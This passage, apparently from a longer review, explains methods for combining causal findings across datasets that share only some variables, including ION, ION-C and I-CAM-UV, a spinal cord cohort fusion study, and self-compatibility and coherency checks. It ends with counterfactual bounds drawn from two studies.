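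Matching works better when the datasets share more variables, because the shared variables are then more likely to include whatever connects Y and Z. If there are N variables in total, each directly linked to at most k others, and there are no hidden common causes, the matching assumption fails for at most a fraction k²/N of randomly chosen pairs. With k = 3 and N = 100, that is at most 9%. The four-variable rule is therefore most useful when two datasets share only a few variables.

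The principle of maximum entropy gives the same answer as matching, but by a different argument. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, and the method chooses the most uncertain distribution that agrees with the available data. When one dataset covers X and Y and another covers Y and Z, this always makes X and Z independent given Y. If both known correlations are 0.6, the predicted correlation between X and Z is again 0.36, whatever the causal directions are.

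Janzing prefers a causal version of maximum entropy that starts with the causes and then maximizes the uncertainty of each effect given its causes. If X and Z are both causes of Y, this version makes them independent, so their predicted correlation is 0 instead of 0.36. His example is a ball that drops into one of three openings. The first opening leads to a fork with two exits, and the other two lead to the same third exit. Ordinary maximum entropy treats the four paths as equally likely, so the first opening gets a probability of one half only because its path forks later. The causal version gives each opening a probability of one third.

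*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) describes a similar oddity in statistical data. Suppose we know only the averages, variances and correlation of a numerical variable X and a yes-or-no variable Y. Ordinary maximum entropy then makes the distribution of X a mixture of two bell curves, one for each value of Y. This would be strange if X caused Y, because the distribution of the cause would already contain information about its effect.

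Janzing reports a proof that when every pair of three variables has been measured, but never all three together, any conditional independence that holds among them in reality also holds in the maximum-entropy distribution. However, that distribution can also contain independences that don't exist in reality. In the earlier example of two coins and a variable that is 1 exactly when they differ, the method would produce three independent coins, even though any two of the variables determine the third.

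### Information in the prediction errors

*Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) uses a source of information that the other methods don't use. In its example, one laboratory records lifestyle, a blood test and a disease. Another records genetic data and the same blood test, but not the disease. The second laboratory wants to predict the disease from the blood test and the genetic data, although no dataset contains both the genetic data and the disease.

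Guo and colleagues prove that the two laboratories' predictions can agree on average for each blood-test result and still differ from the correct ones by any amount. But if genes affect the disease, they also affect the errors the first laboratory makes when it predicts disease without them.

Suppose a measure of disease severity rises by b for each unit of a genetic score G, and that G is independent of lifestyle and the blood test. The first laboratory's prediction error is then b(G − average of G) plus random noise. If the noise is symmetric, the average cubed error is

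average of (error)³ = b³ × average of (G − average of G)³.

The second laboratory can measure the last factor. If it is 3 and the first laboratory's average cubed error is 24, then b³ = 24/3 = 8 and b = 2. Squared errors work less well because they include the noise and are the same whether b is positive or negative. The cubes work only if the genetic score has a lopsided distribution. If the score is normally distributed, both averages are zero and the data give no information about b.

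In simulations where the outcome was a weighted sum, the method had an average squared error of 0.32, compared with 0.31 for a model trained on data with all the relevant variables and 0.45 for filling in the missing variable's average. When the missing variable had a strongly curved effect, the method's error was 0.67, compared with 0.18 for the model trained on all the variables and 1.31 for filling in the average. In another test, the method did better than a model trained directly on complete records when fewer than about 100 complete records were available.

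All of these data were artificial, and Guo and colleagues don't consider the method ready for practical use. Real laboratories leave out many causes of disease. If diet were missing as well and had a lopsided distribution, the estimated effect of genes would wrongly include the influence of diet.

### Judging causal models by their predictions

The test on 20 datasets did not require knowing the true causal graph, which is the main advantage of using such predictions to evaluate causal discovery in general. Janzing (2018) proposed an early version of this approach in *Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension*.

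The proposal treats causal discovery as ordinary machine learning, except that each training example is a set of variables instead of a person or an image. Suppose an analyst tests whether X and Y are independent given Z for many triples of variables, finds a graph that fits the results, and uses it to predict the results of the remaining tests. The graph may overfit, because a sufficiently flexible class of graphs could fit almost any results without predicting new ones.

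Learning theory measures this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, h. It is the largest number of tests for which the class contains a graph to match every possible combination of results. If the analyst draws k tests at random, then with probability at least 1 − η,

error on all tests ≤ error on the k tests + 2 √[(h (ln(2k/h) + 1) − ln(η/9)) / k].

The last term is small when k is much larger than h. For n variables and graphs with at most one path between any two of them, h is at most n(log₂ n + 1). With 1,000 variables, there are about 500 million possible tests on triples, but h is at most about 11,000. About 9 million tests would be enough to guarantee, with 90% probability, that a graph that fits all of them mispredicts at most 20% of the possible tests.

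The guarantee is much weaker with fewer variables. With 100 variables, the same calculation requires about 645,000 tests, but only 485,100 exist. Janzing and colleagues write that the bound becomes useful at about 50 variables, but according to their formula and their limit on h, it becomes useful nearer 120.

The bound concerns only how well the graph predicts the results of independence tests, so it holds even if the graph is false or the tests are poor. But it requires the analyst to draw the tests at random, and in practice the available datasets determine which variables appear together. Doctors, for example, tend to record variables together when they suspect a connection, so a graph that fits the recorded sets may do worse on the others. Janzing and colleagues concede that they have no formal answer to this objection, but they hope that unobserved sets of variables are often similar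 enough to observed ones for the bound to serve as a guide. In simulations where a standard discovery algorithm chose its own tests, its error on those tests was usually close to its error on all the tests, at least for larger graphs.

A graph that predicts every correlation correctly may still predict the wrong effect of an intervention. Tsamardinos and colleagues did not test any predictions about interventions, and they acknowledge that their results don't directly support a causal reading of the graphs. In the river example, all seven remaining graphs predict a correlation of 0.7 between the two gauges, but only three predict that the level at the bridge would change if engineers raised the upstream level.

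River levels don't affect rainfall, which rules out every graph with an arrow from Y to X. Only X → Y → Z → W and X ↔ Y → Z → W are left, and in both, raising the upstream level by one standard deviation raises the level at the bridge by 0.7.

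## Joining causal graphs from two hospital cohorts

The river example had only four variables, so it was easy to list all 14 graphs that fitted both datasets. Hospital cohorts can have dozens of variables. The general problem is to find every graph over all the variables that agrees with the graph learned from each dataset. Two graphs agree if they imply the same dependences and independences among the variables recorded in that dataset.

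The list can be short if the datasets reveal causal directions. *ION-C* (Nair, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the four-variable problem in which one dataset shows X → Y → W and the other shows X → Z → W. Only two graphs then remain, X → Y → Z → W and X → Z → Y → W.

### Listing every graph that fits

Tillman, Danks and Glymour published the first general method in 2008, in *Integrating locally learned causal structures with overlapping variables*. Their algorithm, Integration of Overlapping Networks (ION), starts with a graph that links every pair of variables. It deletes any link that an input graph rules out and copies the arrowheads established in the input graphs. It then looks for the smallest sets of further changes that block every route between variables that should be independent. Finally, it tries deleting more links and keeps each result that agrees with all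 the inputs. Tillman and colleagues prove that the final list contains exactly the graphs that agree with the inputs.

They also back-tested ION on data about brain size and IQ. They split the variables into two overlapping sets, learned a graph from each and gave both graphs to ION. It returned a single graph, identical to the one a standard algorithm learned from all the variables together. This was a fairly easy test, because both sets came from the same people and the full graph combined the links of the two smaller ones. The test also compared ION's graph with another algorithm's output rather than with the true graph.

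Stacking the datasets in one table and filling in the missing columns is an obvious alternative, but it worked poorly when Tillman and colleagues tried it on simulated data. They used a standard method that alternates between filling gaps and learning a graph. The resulting graph linked almost every variable to every other, and adding more data did not help.

ION has two main weaknesses. The number of steps grows so fast that it could be tested only on graphs of four and six variables. It also has no good way to handle conflicts. If one input graph shows X → Y and another shows Y → X, ION ignores both directions, which makes its list of graphs longer. Some conflicts leave it with no graph.

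Tillman and Spirtes addressed the second weakness in 2011 with Integration of Overlapping Datasets (IOD), which works from the datasets instead of finished graphs. When several datasets include the same variables, IOD combines their p-values before deciding whether the variables are independent. For two tests whose p-values have product k, the usual formula gives a combined p-value of k(1 − ln k). If one dataset gives 0.04 and the other 0.20, separate tests at the 5% level would find a link only in the first, and the two graphs would conflict. The combined p-value is 0.008 × (1 + 4.83) = 0.047, so IOD treats the variables as dependent in both.

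*Constraint-based Causal Discovery from Multiple Interventions over Overlapping Variable Sets* (Triantafillou and Tsamardinos, 2015) adds experimental data, which can reveal causal directions that observational data leave open. Its algorithm, COmbINE, turns each test result into a constraint on the paths in the graph and ranks the constraints by how clear the results were, so that it can handle conflicts. It then summarizes which features the possible graphs share and which vary, instead of listing every graph. The paper applies COmbINE to four datasets on proteins in single cells, collected under three different interventions.

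### Using the shape of the data

With only two variables in each dataset, independence tests reveal almost nothing about which variable causes the other. *Integrating overlapping datasets using bivariate causal discovery* (Dhir and Lee, 2019) mentions studies that link obesity to low vitamin D and others that link obesity to heart failure. To learn how vitamin D relates to heart failure, Dhir and Lee propose using methods that infer causal direction from the shape of the data.

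A die and a coin show how this can work. Let X be the roll of the die, and let Y be X plus the result of the coin toss, counted as 0 or 1. Whatever X is, Y is equally likely to be X or X + 1. The reverse relation is less regular. If Y is 4, X is equally likely to be 3 or 4, but if Y is 1, X must be 1. The random part is therefore independent of the starting value only in the causal direction. (If the effect is linear and everything is normally distributed, both directions fit equally well and this method fails.)

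Suppose such methods show that Y causes X, that Y and Z share a hidden cause, and that nothing else connects either pair. Then X cannot affect Z, because Y would then affect Z through X. Z cannot affect X either, because the hidden cause of Y and Z would then also be a common cause of X and Y. Independence tests would not rule out an effect in either direction between X and Z.

This reasoning requires a method that can determine whether one variable affects another, the two share a hidden common cause, or both. Dhir and Lee acknowledge that few methods can do this, and only under strong assumptions. They suggest that experts or experiments could sometimes supply the same information.

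CD-MiNi, which Huang and colleagues published in 2020, also uses the shape of the data's distribution. It assumes that all effects are linear and that the random variation is not normally distributed, and it produces a single complete graph.

### How many graphs remain

ION-C solves the same problem as ION but much faster. Nair and colleagues wrote the requirements as logical rules, such as "no variable may cause itself", and gave them to a general-purpose solver. They tested ION-C on simulated graphs with up to 25 variables. For the larger graphs, many runs exceeded the four-hour limit unless there were few links or the datasets shared many variables.

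The table shows results for densely linked graphs of eight variables, split between two datasets.

| Variables in each dataset | Shared variables | Pairs never recorded together | Median number of graphs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 25,648 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 161 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The 25,648 graphs are a tiny fraction of the roughly 784 billion possible on eight variables, but they are still too many for anyone to examine individually.

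A long list can be useful if most of its graphs agree about a particular link. Across the simulations, when at least 90% of the graphs agreed that a link was present or absent, they were right more than 99% of the time. However, the researchers derived the input graphs from the true graph, so the inputs contained no errors. The graphs also often fell short of that level of agreement. With 15 variables and little overlap, they reached it for only about 38% of pairs.

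They also applied ION-C to two rounds of the European Social Survey. One round covered welfare and the other fairness, and the researchers chose eight questions specific to each round and eight common to both. ION-C found 2,046 graphs. Of these, 1,984 contained a link between two questions from different rounds: whether governments should ensure a decent standard of living for old people, and whether the top 10% of earners are paid fairly. Half of these graphs had the arrow in one direction and half in the other. The link is plausible, but nobody checked it against people who had answered both questions. The share of graphs that include a link equals the link's probability only if every graph was equally likely to begin with.

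### An arrow between variables never recorded together

Suzuki, Kanamori and colleagues (2026) use data in *I-CAM-UV* to tell whether a link runs through an unrecorded variable. They assume that effects are non-linear and that the effects of different causes add up. Suppose the severity of an infection is a patient's age, a, plus random variation, n, and the length of the hospital stay depends on the square of the severity. Since (a + n)² = a² + 2an + n², stays vary more among older patients. A direct effect of age with separate random variation would not produce this pattern, so the pattern can reveal the intermediate step even in a dataset that doesn't record infections.

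One of their examples has four variables, which are given medical names here for illustration. Hospital 1 records age, infection and length of stay. Its graph is age → infection → stay, with no sign of unrecorded variables. Hospital 2 records age, wound size and length of stay. It finds that unrecorded variables connect age with stay and wound size with stay, but that nothing connects age with wound size. Suzuki and colleagues assume that the same graph holds in both hospitals and that no other variables are involved. The full graph then follows in three steps:

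1. Infection is the only variable that Hospital 2 did not record, so the connection between wound size and stay must run through it. Wound size and infection are therefore linked.
2. If infection affected wound size, age would too, through infection. Hospital 2 found no such connection, so wound size must affect infection.
3. If wound size also affected stay directly, it would be an unrecorded common cause of infection and stay in Hospital 1, which found no sign of one.

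The only graph left has arrows from age and wound size to infection, and from infection to stay. It shows that wound size and infection are linked, and in which direction, although neither hospital recorded both.

### One wrong input

In another example from Suzuki and colleagues, one of the input graphs is missing a single true arrow. Three incorrect graphs agree perfectly with both inputs. The method can add an arrow only between variables that no dataset recorded together, or where a dataset suggests a connection through unrecorded variables, so it cannot restore the missing one. Allowing some disagreement with the inputs produces more graphs, but the true one is still not among them.

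Some errors are easier to notice. If Hospital 1 had missed the arrow from infection to stay, no graph would agree with both hospitals, because nothing could explain the connections that Hospital 2 found. But in Suzuki and colleagues' example, the agreement is perfect, so the analyst has no sign that anything is wrong.

Errors in the input graphs are hard to avoid. A graph of eight variables has 28 pairs of variables. If an algorithm judges each pair correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole graph right only 57% of the time. It gets two such graphs both right only 32% of the time.

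Suzuki and colleagues tested I-CAM-UV on simulated data with ten variables, where the inputs contained errors. It found more of the true arrows than overlaying the input graphs did, including arrows between variables never recorded together. But it also added so many false arrows that its overall accuracy was almost the same.

### The spinal cord cohorts

People with spinal cord injuries often develop pressure injuries, which are wounds caused by lying or sitting in one position for too long. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, a study from ETH Zurich and partner institutions, combine two cohorts from the Swiss Paraplegic Center:

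- The injury cohort has 250 patient records about pressure injuries that developed in hospital, including 108 from patients without one.
- The surgery cohort covers 266 episodes of surgery for pressure injuries, in 174 patients.

The researchers analysed 43 possible predictors of length of stay in the injury cohort and 87 in the surgery cohort. Only eight appear in both: age, sex, the level of the spinal injury, its severity, vitamin D, pneumonia, albumin (a blood protein that is often low in ill or poorly nourished people) and haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood.

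Their method has five steps:

1. Fill each gap in the data provisionally with the variable's median or most common value.
2. Pool the two cohorts, keep only length of stay and the eight shared predictors, and learn a partial ancestral graph. Forbid arrows from later variables to earlier ones.
3. Learn a graph for each cohort from all its variables. Require it to follow the directions in the pooled graph, and forbid links between shared variables that the pooled graph leaves unlinked.
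4. Add any link from the pooled graph that the cohort's graph still lacks.
5. Fill the gaps again, this time predicting each variable from its Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting it. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the blankets for length of stay stop changing.

Filling in missing values avoids discarding most of the data. If 30% of each variable's values are missing at random, a test of whether two variables are independent given three others can use only the records with all five values, which is about 42 of 250 (250 × 0.7⁵).

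Unlike ION, the method produces one graph for each cohort rather than a list of all the graphs that fit. It also draws no conclusions about pairs of variables that don't appear together in either cohort. It is meant to use each cohort to help interpret the variables they share.

On simulated data, pooling raised the average F1 score from about 0.63 to 0.71. The score is 1 for a perfect graph and falls with both missed and false links. If missed and false links are equally common, a score of 0.71 means that 29% of the reported links are false and 29% of the true ones are missing.

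### Do age, albumin and haemoglobin affect length of stay?

In the real data, the pooled graph has arrows from age, albumin and haemoglobin to length of stay. Neither cohort shows all three on its own. Nobody knows the true graph, so the pooled graph can't be checked against it directly, but the study's supplement reports several other checks. Each percentage in the table is the share of 100 random resamples of the data in which that link appeared.

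| Check | Age | Albumin | Haemoglobin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort that shows the arrow on its own, using only shared variables | Injury | Surgery | Injury |
| Pooled cohorts, shared variables | 98% | 76% | 100% |
| Injury cohort, all variables | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Surgery cohort, all variables | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Found by a test that needs no filling of gaps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Found by a test based on ranks | Yes | No | Yes |

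The three links almost vanish when the analysis includes all of a cohort's variables. This could mean the effects are indirect. If low haemoglobin prolongs a stay only by slowing wound healing, the link should disappear once the analysis accounts for healing. But it could also mean there is no effect. A severe illness could both lower haemoglobin and prolong the stay, and accounting for its severity would remove the link too.

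The researchers, rather than the algorithm, ruled out arrows from length of stay to the three variables, because those were measured earlier. This rule excludes an effect of length of stay on albumin, but not a common cause of both. To exclude a common cause, the algorithm needs further independences among the shared variables, and errors in testing for them could produce a wrong arrow.

Li and colleagues report that fusion places all three variables in each cohort's blanket for length of stay. Step 4 adds these links itself, so their presence is not further evidence for them. Leaving out step 4 gave the same blankets as no pooling at all. The results matched those of the full method when the researchers kept step 4 but dropped the constraints in step 3. The constraints from the pooled graph therefore had no effect on the blankets, and the method only copied the three links into graphs whose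 own data barely supported them.

Another simulation in the supplement is a reason to distrust the pooled graph itself. It compared pooling two cohorts on their shared variables, as step 2 does, with learning a graph from each cohort and keeping only the links found in both graphs. About 80% of the links kept by this stricter rule were real, compared with roughly 40% of those found by pooling. At the study's usual threshold, none of the three links to length of stay appears in both cohorts' graphs, so the stricter rule would have rejected them all. They could still be real, because the rule also misses many real links.

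The albumin link has the weakest support. It appeared in only 37% of a separate set of resamples, and albumin values are missing for 37% of the injury cohort and 19% of the surgery cohort. Li and colleagues also tried a cautious version of step 4 that adds a link only if its estimated reliability is at least 80%, which excludes albumin. The full method raised the share of variation in length of stay that a model could predict in the injury cohort from 69.4% to 71.8%, but without albumin the figure was only 69.5%. Nearly all of the improvement, which was already within the margin of error, therefore depended on the albumin link. In the surgery cohort, fusion slightly reduced accuracy.

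The result for age depends on how the researchers define age. Their main analysis used age at the time of the spinal injury for one cohort and age at admission for the other. The link appeared in every resample when they used age at injury for both cohorts, but in only 7% of resamples when they used age at admission for both. They attribute the drop to unreliable data on the time between injury and admission. This is plausible, but it means the finding may not apply to a patient's current age.

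Age is also missing for the entire comparison group, which makes up 43% of the injury cohort. Once step 4 has linked age to length of stay, step 5 uses length of stay to help fill in the missing ages, and the filled-in values can then seem to confirm the link. The researchers had already discarded a model from another analysis in the study because of missing data. It appeared to predict pressure injuries almost perfectly, but it was mostly telling the groups apart by the gaps in their records.

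They also tested how well their graphs choose predictors for patients held out of the analysis. For length of stay, the graph-based choice was the best of five approaches in the surgery cohort and the worst in the injury cohort. This test provides no evidence about whether fusion helps, because it used graphs learned from each cohort separately. Repeating the full fusion for every group of held-out patients took too much computing time.

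Neither cohort records the surgical technique, the surgeon's experience or how difficult the wound was to close. Li and colleagues describe their graph as a source of hypotheses and suggest studying, for example, whether raising albumin before surgery improves recovery. Among the shared variables, the evidence supports haemoglobin, and probably age at injury, as predictors of length of stay. As with HDL cholesterol and heart disease, this doesn't show that changing haemoglobin or albumin would shorten anyone's stay.

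## Testing causal discovery for contradictions

Most researchers who use causal discovery don't know the true graph, as with the spinal cord cohorts, but they can still look for contradictions. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) proposes running a discovery algorithm on several subsets of the variables in one dataset, then checking whether a single causal model could explain all the resulting graphs. If none could, the algorithm has made a mistake. Here the analyst has data on all the variables together and leaves some out on purpose.

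### One arrow in two directions

Their example uses the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if it finds the two variables independent, either on their own or given other variables. It then looks for common effects of independent causes, as in smoke → alarm ← weak battery, and uses them to work out the direction of the arrows. It assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

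In a fictional example, a survey records each person's diet as one of four equally common types, which combine high or low salt with high or low fibre. Of the two, only salt affects blood pressure, which is high in 40% of people on high-salt diets and 20% of people on low-salt diets. A gene unrelated to diet also raises blood pressure. The region where people live affects how much fibre they eat, but not how much salt.

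Suppose the analyst first runs PC on just diet, blood pressure and the gene. Diet and the gene are independent, and blood pressure depends on both, so PC returns diet → blood pressure ← gene. According to this graph, putting everyone on a low-salt diet would reduce the share with high blood pressure from 30% to 20%.

Next, the analyst replaces the gene with region. Region and blood pressure are independent, because region affects only fibre. Diet depends on both, so PC returns region → diet ← blood pressure. In this graph diet does not affect blood pressure, so the share would stay at 30% whatever people ate.

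The two graphs cannot both be right. The second is wrong because the data violate faithfulness. Region affects diet and diet affects blood pressure, yet region and blood pressure are independent.

Ordinary cross-validation would miss this error because it splits the data by person instead of by variable, learning a model from some people and testing it on the others. Region and blood pressure are independent in the whole population, so both parts of the data show the same misleading pattern, and a larger survey would too.

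### Two kinds of agreement

Faller and colleagues define two ways in which graphs can agree. They agree about interventions if one larger causal model could generate the data and match every effect that an analyst could compute from any of the graphs. They agree as graphs if one larger graph reduces to each of them when the analyst hides the variables that the smaller graph lacks. Hiding a variable H turns X → H → Y into X → Y, and X ← H → Y into X ↔ Y.

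Causal graphs can fit together and still imply contradictory effects of an intervention. For example, an algorithm that never draws any arrows outputs only empty graphs, which always fit together. Because these graphs have no arrow from diet to blood pressure, putting everyone on a low-salt diet should leave the rate of high blood pressure at 30%. They also have no confounders, so comparing diets within each region should also give the correct rate, but that calculation gives 20%.

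Conversely, two graphs can disagree even when the smaller one predicts the right effect. Suppose salt raises blood pressure, high blood pressure causes strokes, fibre protects against strokes directly, and people's fibre intake is unrelated to their salt intake. A graph of diet, blood pressure and stroke has arrows from diet to both of the others, so diet is formally a common cause. But it creates no confounding, because different parts of the diet affect blood pressure and stroke. A smaller graph with only blood pressure → stroke therefore predicts the right effect of lowering blood pressure. The two graphs still disagree, because hiding diet in the larger one leaves an extra link, blood pressure ↔ stroke, that the smaller one lacks.

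Faller and colleagues prove that graphs that agree as graphs also agree about interventions if the data contain every independence that the graphs imply. The empty graphs fail this condition. They also concede that comparing graphs relies on an assumption close to faithfulness, which is awkward because the test is supposed to detect violations of faithfulness.

### Does the score track real errors?

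In practice, algorithms contradict themselves so often that a pass-or-fail test would be of little use. Faller and colleagues therefore use two incompatibility scores to measure the amount of contradiction. Both scores are zero if there is no contradiction.

The interventional score covers every pair of variables for which an effect can be computed from at least one graph. It is the share of these pairs where the graphs give significantly different effects, or where the effect can be computed from a small graph but not from the full graph of all the variables, or vice versa. It works only for linear effects. The graphical score is the average number of differences between each small graph and the corresponding part of the full graph. If the full graph in the survey example had the arrow from diet to blood pressure, the first small graph would match it and the second would have one arrow reversed,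 for a score of 0.5.

The researchers tested the scores on simulated data, where they knew the true graph. Each dataset had 1,000 observations of ten variables, and they ran the algorithms on 40 random subsets of five variables. They measured the true error with the structural Hamming distance, which counts the links that are missing, extra or wrongly oriented.

The main test used RCD, an algorithm that allows hidden common causes but assumes linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed. These assumptions held in all 100 datasets, but RCD's results still often contradicted each other. The interventional score had a correlation of 0.52 with the true error, after adjustment for how densely linked the true graph was, so it accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variation (0.52² ≈ 0.27).

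They also used the scores to choose between two settings of an algorithm or between two algorithms. FCI is a version of PC that allows for hidden common causes, and GES searches for the graph that best balances fit and simplicity. The table shows how often the choice with the better score had fewer errors and how often it had more. The remaining cases were ties.

| Choice | Score | Fewer errors | More errors |
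|---|---|---|---|
| Two settings of RCD | Interventional | 68% | 28% |
| Two settings of FCI | Interventional | 62% | 24% |
| Two settings of PC | Graphical | 58% | 27% |
| PC or GES | Graphical | 43% | 25% |
| PC or GES | Interventional | 28% | 40% |

The interventional score did not work for PC and GES. Both algorithms assume there are no hidden common causes, but leaving out variables can create some. In the clinic example at the start, leaving out age would make it a hidden confounder. An algorithm can then contradict itself on the subsets even if its graph of all the variables is right.

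A graph with fewer wrong links doesn't necessarily predict interventions better. When the researchers instead counted wrong predictions about interventions, the graphical score was no better than chance at choosing between the two settings of PC. With the most favourable reading of each graph, it picked the better setting in 33% of datasets and the worse one in 34%. With the least favourable reading, the figures were 32% and 33%. Wrong predictions about interventions probably matter more than wrong links to someone who wants to act on the graph.

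### A perfect score with a poor graph

Faller and colleagues also ran four analyses of a well-known dataset on signalling proteins in single cells, for which biologists have an accepted graph. Two used a kernel test, which can detect non-linear dependence. The F1 score here measures whether the algorithm found the right links, regardless of their direction.

| | RCD | FCI, linear test | FCI, kernel test | PC, kernel test |
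|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional score | 0 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Graphical score | 6.65 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Errors in the graph | 84 | 62 | 24 | 20 |
| F1 score | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The graphical score correctly ranks the two analyses that use the kernel test above the others. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single dataset, and the algorithms produce different types of graph, so their errors are not strictly comparable. FCI with the kernel test also had a perfect graphical score despite making 24 errors.

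RCD had a perfect interventional score and the most errors, probably because no effect could be computed from its full graph. An algorithm can avoid contradictions by not making claims. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts variables by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each one is. It draws an arrow from each variable to all the later ones and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Removing a variable does not change the order of the rest, so graphs learned from different subsets of the variables are always compatible. The hidden common causes make every effect unidentifiable, so there are no effect estimates to conflict either. The algorithm passes both tests on any data, although entropy has nothing to do with causal direction.

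Without the hidden common causes, the same algorithm's outputs would contradict each other on almost any dataset. If it puts three variables in the order A, B, C, its graph of all three implies that an analyst must adjust for A to find the effect of B on C. Its graph of B and C alone implies that no adjustment is needed, but the effects calculated with and without adjustment almost always differ.

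*Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) found a similar problem with a score for lists of causal statements about pairs of variables. The score got worse on average as the researchers added errors to correct lists. But several language models got good scores with lists that linked too many variables to be very informative. Among the less dense lists, more capable models tended to have better scores.

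Passing the test is better evidence if the graphs make a risky prediction. In one of Faller and colleagues' examples, two independent variables affect I, which affects K, which affects J. One subset of the data leaves out J and the other leaves out I. The correlations within the two subsets allow any correlation between I and J from 0.59 to 0.96. But FCI infers from the second subset that K affects J and that the two have no common cause. Since I affects K, it cannot also affect J by another route, so I and J must be independent given K, and their correlation must be 0.77. The full data could easily have contradicted this, so finding a correlation of 0.77 would support the graphs just as correctly predicting a held-out correlation would.

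A failed test doesn't reveal which graph is wrong, and the graph of all the variables could be correct while a graph from one of the subsets is not. Faller and colleagues argue that a user still shouldn't trust the full graph, because the contradiction shows that an assumption is false or the sample is too small, and the algorithm may have been right by luck. They give no threshold above which a user should reject the results.

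### Checking a graph against its own tests

Running an algorithm on dozens of subsets can take a long time. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster check for PC and related algorithms. PC keeps only part of the information from its independence tests, so its final graph may contradict some of their results. The coherency score is the share of these tests whose results agree with the graph, and computing it requires no further tests.

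In one of their examples, X raises Y by 2 directly and lowers it by 2 through Z and W, so X and Y are independent. PC deletes the link between them and returns the chain X – Z – W – Y. But the ends of a chain should be dependent, so the graph contradicts the test result that PC used to delete the link.

The researchers applied the coherency score to an example dataset on cars from the documentation of a popular causal inference library. PC runs on it without visible conflict, but the score is 0.917, so about one test in twelve contradicts the graph.

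The score can also help to distinguish false assumptions from small samples. It approaches 1 as the sample grows if the assumptions hold, but may stay lower if they don't. For example, suppose four variables form a ring, and each neighbouring pair shares a hidden cause. PC's score is then 15/16 even with unlimited data, whereas FCI, which allows for hidden causes, reaches 1.

Faltenbacher and colleagues prove that this check finds every error detectable from PC's tests and graph alone. Some errors can't be detected from these. Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z, with an effect of 0.2 at each step. The correlation between X and Z is then only about 0.04, so PC usually misses it, deletes the link between X and Z, and returns X → Y ← Z. This graph is wrong but agrees with every test PC ran.

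An extra test could expose a contradiction, because PC's graph implies that X and Z are dependent given Y, when in fact they are independent. However, if PC's graph were true, this dependence would also be only about 0.04, and the test would probably miss it. The contradiction would appear either way, so it would indicate only that the sample is too small to decide.

### When agreement is automatic

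More tests don't always provide more evidence. Faller and Janzing (2025) point out in *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* that the laws of probability determine some test results once others are known. In their example, X and Y are linked and Z is unrelated to both, but one test wrongly finds that Y and Z are dependent. The table compares the six possible tests with the true graph and with the false chain X → Y → Z.

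| Test | Result | True graph | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Dependent | Agrees | Agrees |
| Y and Z | Dependent (wrong) | Disagrees | Agrees |
| X and Z | Independent | Agrees | Disagrees |
| X and Y given Z | Dependent | Agrees | Agrees |
| Y and Z given X | Dependent (wrong) | Disagrees | Agrees |
| X and Z given Y | Independent | Agrees | Agrees |

The chain agrees with five of the six test results, and the true graph with only four. But the second wrong result follows from the first. If Z is independent of X, and also independent of Y given X, it must be independent of Y. So a dataset that shows Y and Z as dependent, and X and Z as independent, will almost always show Y and Z as dependent given X too. The dependence of X and Y given Z follows from other results for a similar reason. Without these two tests, each graph agrees with three of the remaining four. The results still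 conflict with both graphs, but they no longer favour the chain.

On simulated data, Faller and Janzing confirmed that tests rarely contradict results that already follow from earlier tests. They then learned graphs from the protein data and checked them with further tests. Tests whose results did not already follow from earlier ones contradicted the graphs more often than a set that also included tests whose results did. None of the graphs matched the accepted one, so leaving out the tests with implied results gave a more accurate impression of the graphs.

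The same caution applies to self-compatibility. When two subsets of variables both contain X and Y, the algorithm uses the same rows each time to test whether X and Y are independent. If it links them in both graphs, the agreement may be one result counted twice.

### Ruling out explanations of individual outcomes

Causal graphs do not determine what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Even a perfect trial may not answer this counterfactual question, since it shows only one of each person's potential outcomes. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* shows that a second study with a different variable can rule out some of the possible answers.

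Suppose 50% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and harm the other half. A trial of any size would give the same result in both cases. Let λ be the share of patients who never recover, with or without the treatment. Since half recover in each group, the share who always recover must also be λ, and the remaining patients divide equally between those who recover only with the treatment and those who recover only without it. Any λ from 0 to 0.5 is consistent with the trial.

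A second study records an enzyme but not the treatment. It finds that 60% of patients have the enzyme and that nobody without it recovers. Some patients received the treatment and others did not, regardless of whether they had the enzyme. The 40% without the enzyme must therefore be people who never recover, with or without the treatment, so λ is at least 0.4.

| Type of patient | Share allowed by the trial | Share allowed by both studies |
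|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 0–50% | 40–50% |
| Always recovers | 0–50% | 40–50% |
| Recovers only with treatment | 0–50% | 0–10% |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0–50% | 0–10% |

Alice took the treatment and recovered. Based on the trial alone, the probability that she recovered because of the treatment could be anything from 0 to 100%. With both studies it is at most 20%, even though neither study recorded the treatment and the enzyme together. This is because 50% of treated patients recover, and at most 10% of patients recover only with treatment.

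In general, if a share θ of patients have the enzyme, λ must be at least 1 − θ. If θ were exactly 50%, everyone with the enzyme would recover and nobody else would, so the treatment could not affect anyone's recovery.

Some statisticians, including Philip Dawid, have objected that counterfactual claims are metaphysical because no data could refute them. The example partly answers this objection. Measuring another variable refuted the claim that the treatment determines every patient's outcome, which adding more patients to the original trial could not have done.

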